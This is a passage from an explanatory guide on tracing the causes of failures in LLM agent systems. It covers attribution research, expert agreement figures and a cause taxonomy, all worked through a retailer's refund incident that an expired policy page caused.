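The first mistake in a run may be unrelated to the failure. Suppose the model requests the wrong order number, gets an error and corrects itself, and the policy search then returns version 8. The refund would have gone out even if the model had requested the right order number from the start.

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the clearance conversations, that error is the search result. Chen, Wang and colleagues define it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, so if a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they assign the failure to that component. If the refund rules had included a check for clearance goods, but a bug had made it pass everything, they would blame the check,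 while Zhang and colleagues would still blame the search. Both answers are useful because the retailer would want to fix both the search and the check.

Neither definition covers the index rebuild, which happened six hours before the first affected conversation. A tool that reads one run at a time can at best identify the search. Someone has to check the lifecycle records to trace the problem from the search to the archive folder.

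People also disagree about where a run went wrong. In Chen and Wang's study, three experts labeled failures independently before discussing them. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In Zhang's study, the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) found much less agreement. Three experts marked every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps anyone marked, all three experts marked 16 percent, two marked 28 percent, and only one marked 56 percent. Part of the gap comes from the task, because people asked to list every harmful step will differ more than people asked to pick one. Some of the disagreement was also about strategy. One expert might expect an agent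 to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

When the researchers scored models on how well they ranked the steps by expert agreement, the best model reached 0.44 out of 1 on hand-built systems. Random choice scored 0.13. The best score is still too low to be reliable, so the researchers go too far in concluding that models' poor results in earlier work came from benchmarks that accept only one answer, not from any lack of ability. Their advice to combine answers from different developers' models is more convincing, because those models made different mistakes and combining their answers worked better than asking one model several times. The retailer could do the same with people by having two employees attribute the same 20 refunds before either sees the other's answer.

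### Why "the model made a mistake" is rarely enough

An incident report that records only that the model approved refunds it should have refused doesn't explain the October failure. The same model snapshot refused similar requests on October 4, so the unchanged model can't explain why the results changed overnight. Such a report also doesn't help anyone decide what to repair or predict when the fault will return.

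Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of cause, which usually occur together. *System factors* are training and design choices that stay the same from one use to the next, including the system prompt and the harness. *Contextual factors* are the task, tools and information available in a particular use. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. They may involve observation (missing an input), understanding (missing its significance), decision-making (choosing a bad course) or execution (carrying out a good one badly). The researchers use "cognitive" only to sort behavior, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

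| Kind of cause | In the October incident | Evidence | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The rebuild job read the archive folder, and the refund rules had no check for clearance goods | Change logs, release record | The engineers |
| Contextual | The model's input contained an expired page | Stored search results and inputs | Whoever maintains the policy pages |
| Cognitive | The page gave its expiry date, and the model's output relied on it anyway | Model output, reasoning text, replays | The engineers, by changing how the harness presents documents |

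Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, so investigators tend to find them first, but they arise from the other two kinds of cause. Aviation investigators use a similar scheme to trace a pilot's unsafe act to the conditions, supervision and company practices that made it more likely. The categories can overlap, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the rebuild job is part of the system, but the page it supplied is context. It doesn't matter much which label the team chooses, as long as it looks for causes of each kind.

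The team can also use the cognitive row to design another replay. In version 8, the expiry date was at the top, far from the paragraph on clearance goods, so the replay would put the date directly above that paragraph. If the model then refuses most of the refunds, the original error was probably an observation error, and the harness should attach the date to every passage it retrieves. If the model still requests the refunds, moving the date won't help.

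Sometimes the model is the main cause. The team may find that the input was complete and correct and nothing had changed, yet the model still requests a wrong refund in 4 percent of reruns. That percentage is a much more useful finding than "the model made a mistake" because the retailer can compare it with its failure criterion and measure it again on the next model.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete trace may support several causal explanations and can be "attached to the wrong explanation". It advises investigators to attribute an incident to the earliest failure that the trace supports. For the October refunds, that is the rebuild job, because the lifecycle records, stored inputs and replays all point to it.

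### Fixing the cause and keeping the case

The engineers remove the archive folder from the rebuild job and make the job reject any page past its expiry date. They also add a rule to the payment service that blocks refunds on clearance goods unless the item is faulty. The retailer needs both fixes because the payment rule would have stopped the payments whatever had gone wrong in the search, but not the agent's false promises.

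Each repair needs its own test. A search for "return clearance item" should find version 9 and not version 8. Before relying on this test, the engineers should check that it fails on the saved copy of the faulty index. Another test submits a payment request for an unwanted clearance item, which the system should reject. The team also adds the 20 replayed conversations to its evaluation set, with the customers' names removed, and runs each one several times.

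After the release, the search from step 3 should run every day, and its count should fall from about 120 to two or fewer. If it falls only to 40, something else is also wrong.

Eleven of the 1,320 refunds had only version 9 in the model's input. They amount to one a day, about the same as before the rebuild, so they probably have other causes. The incident report should list them as unexplained and not attribute them to the index.
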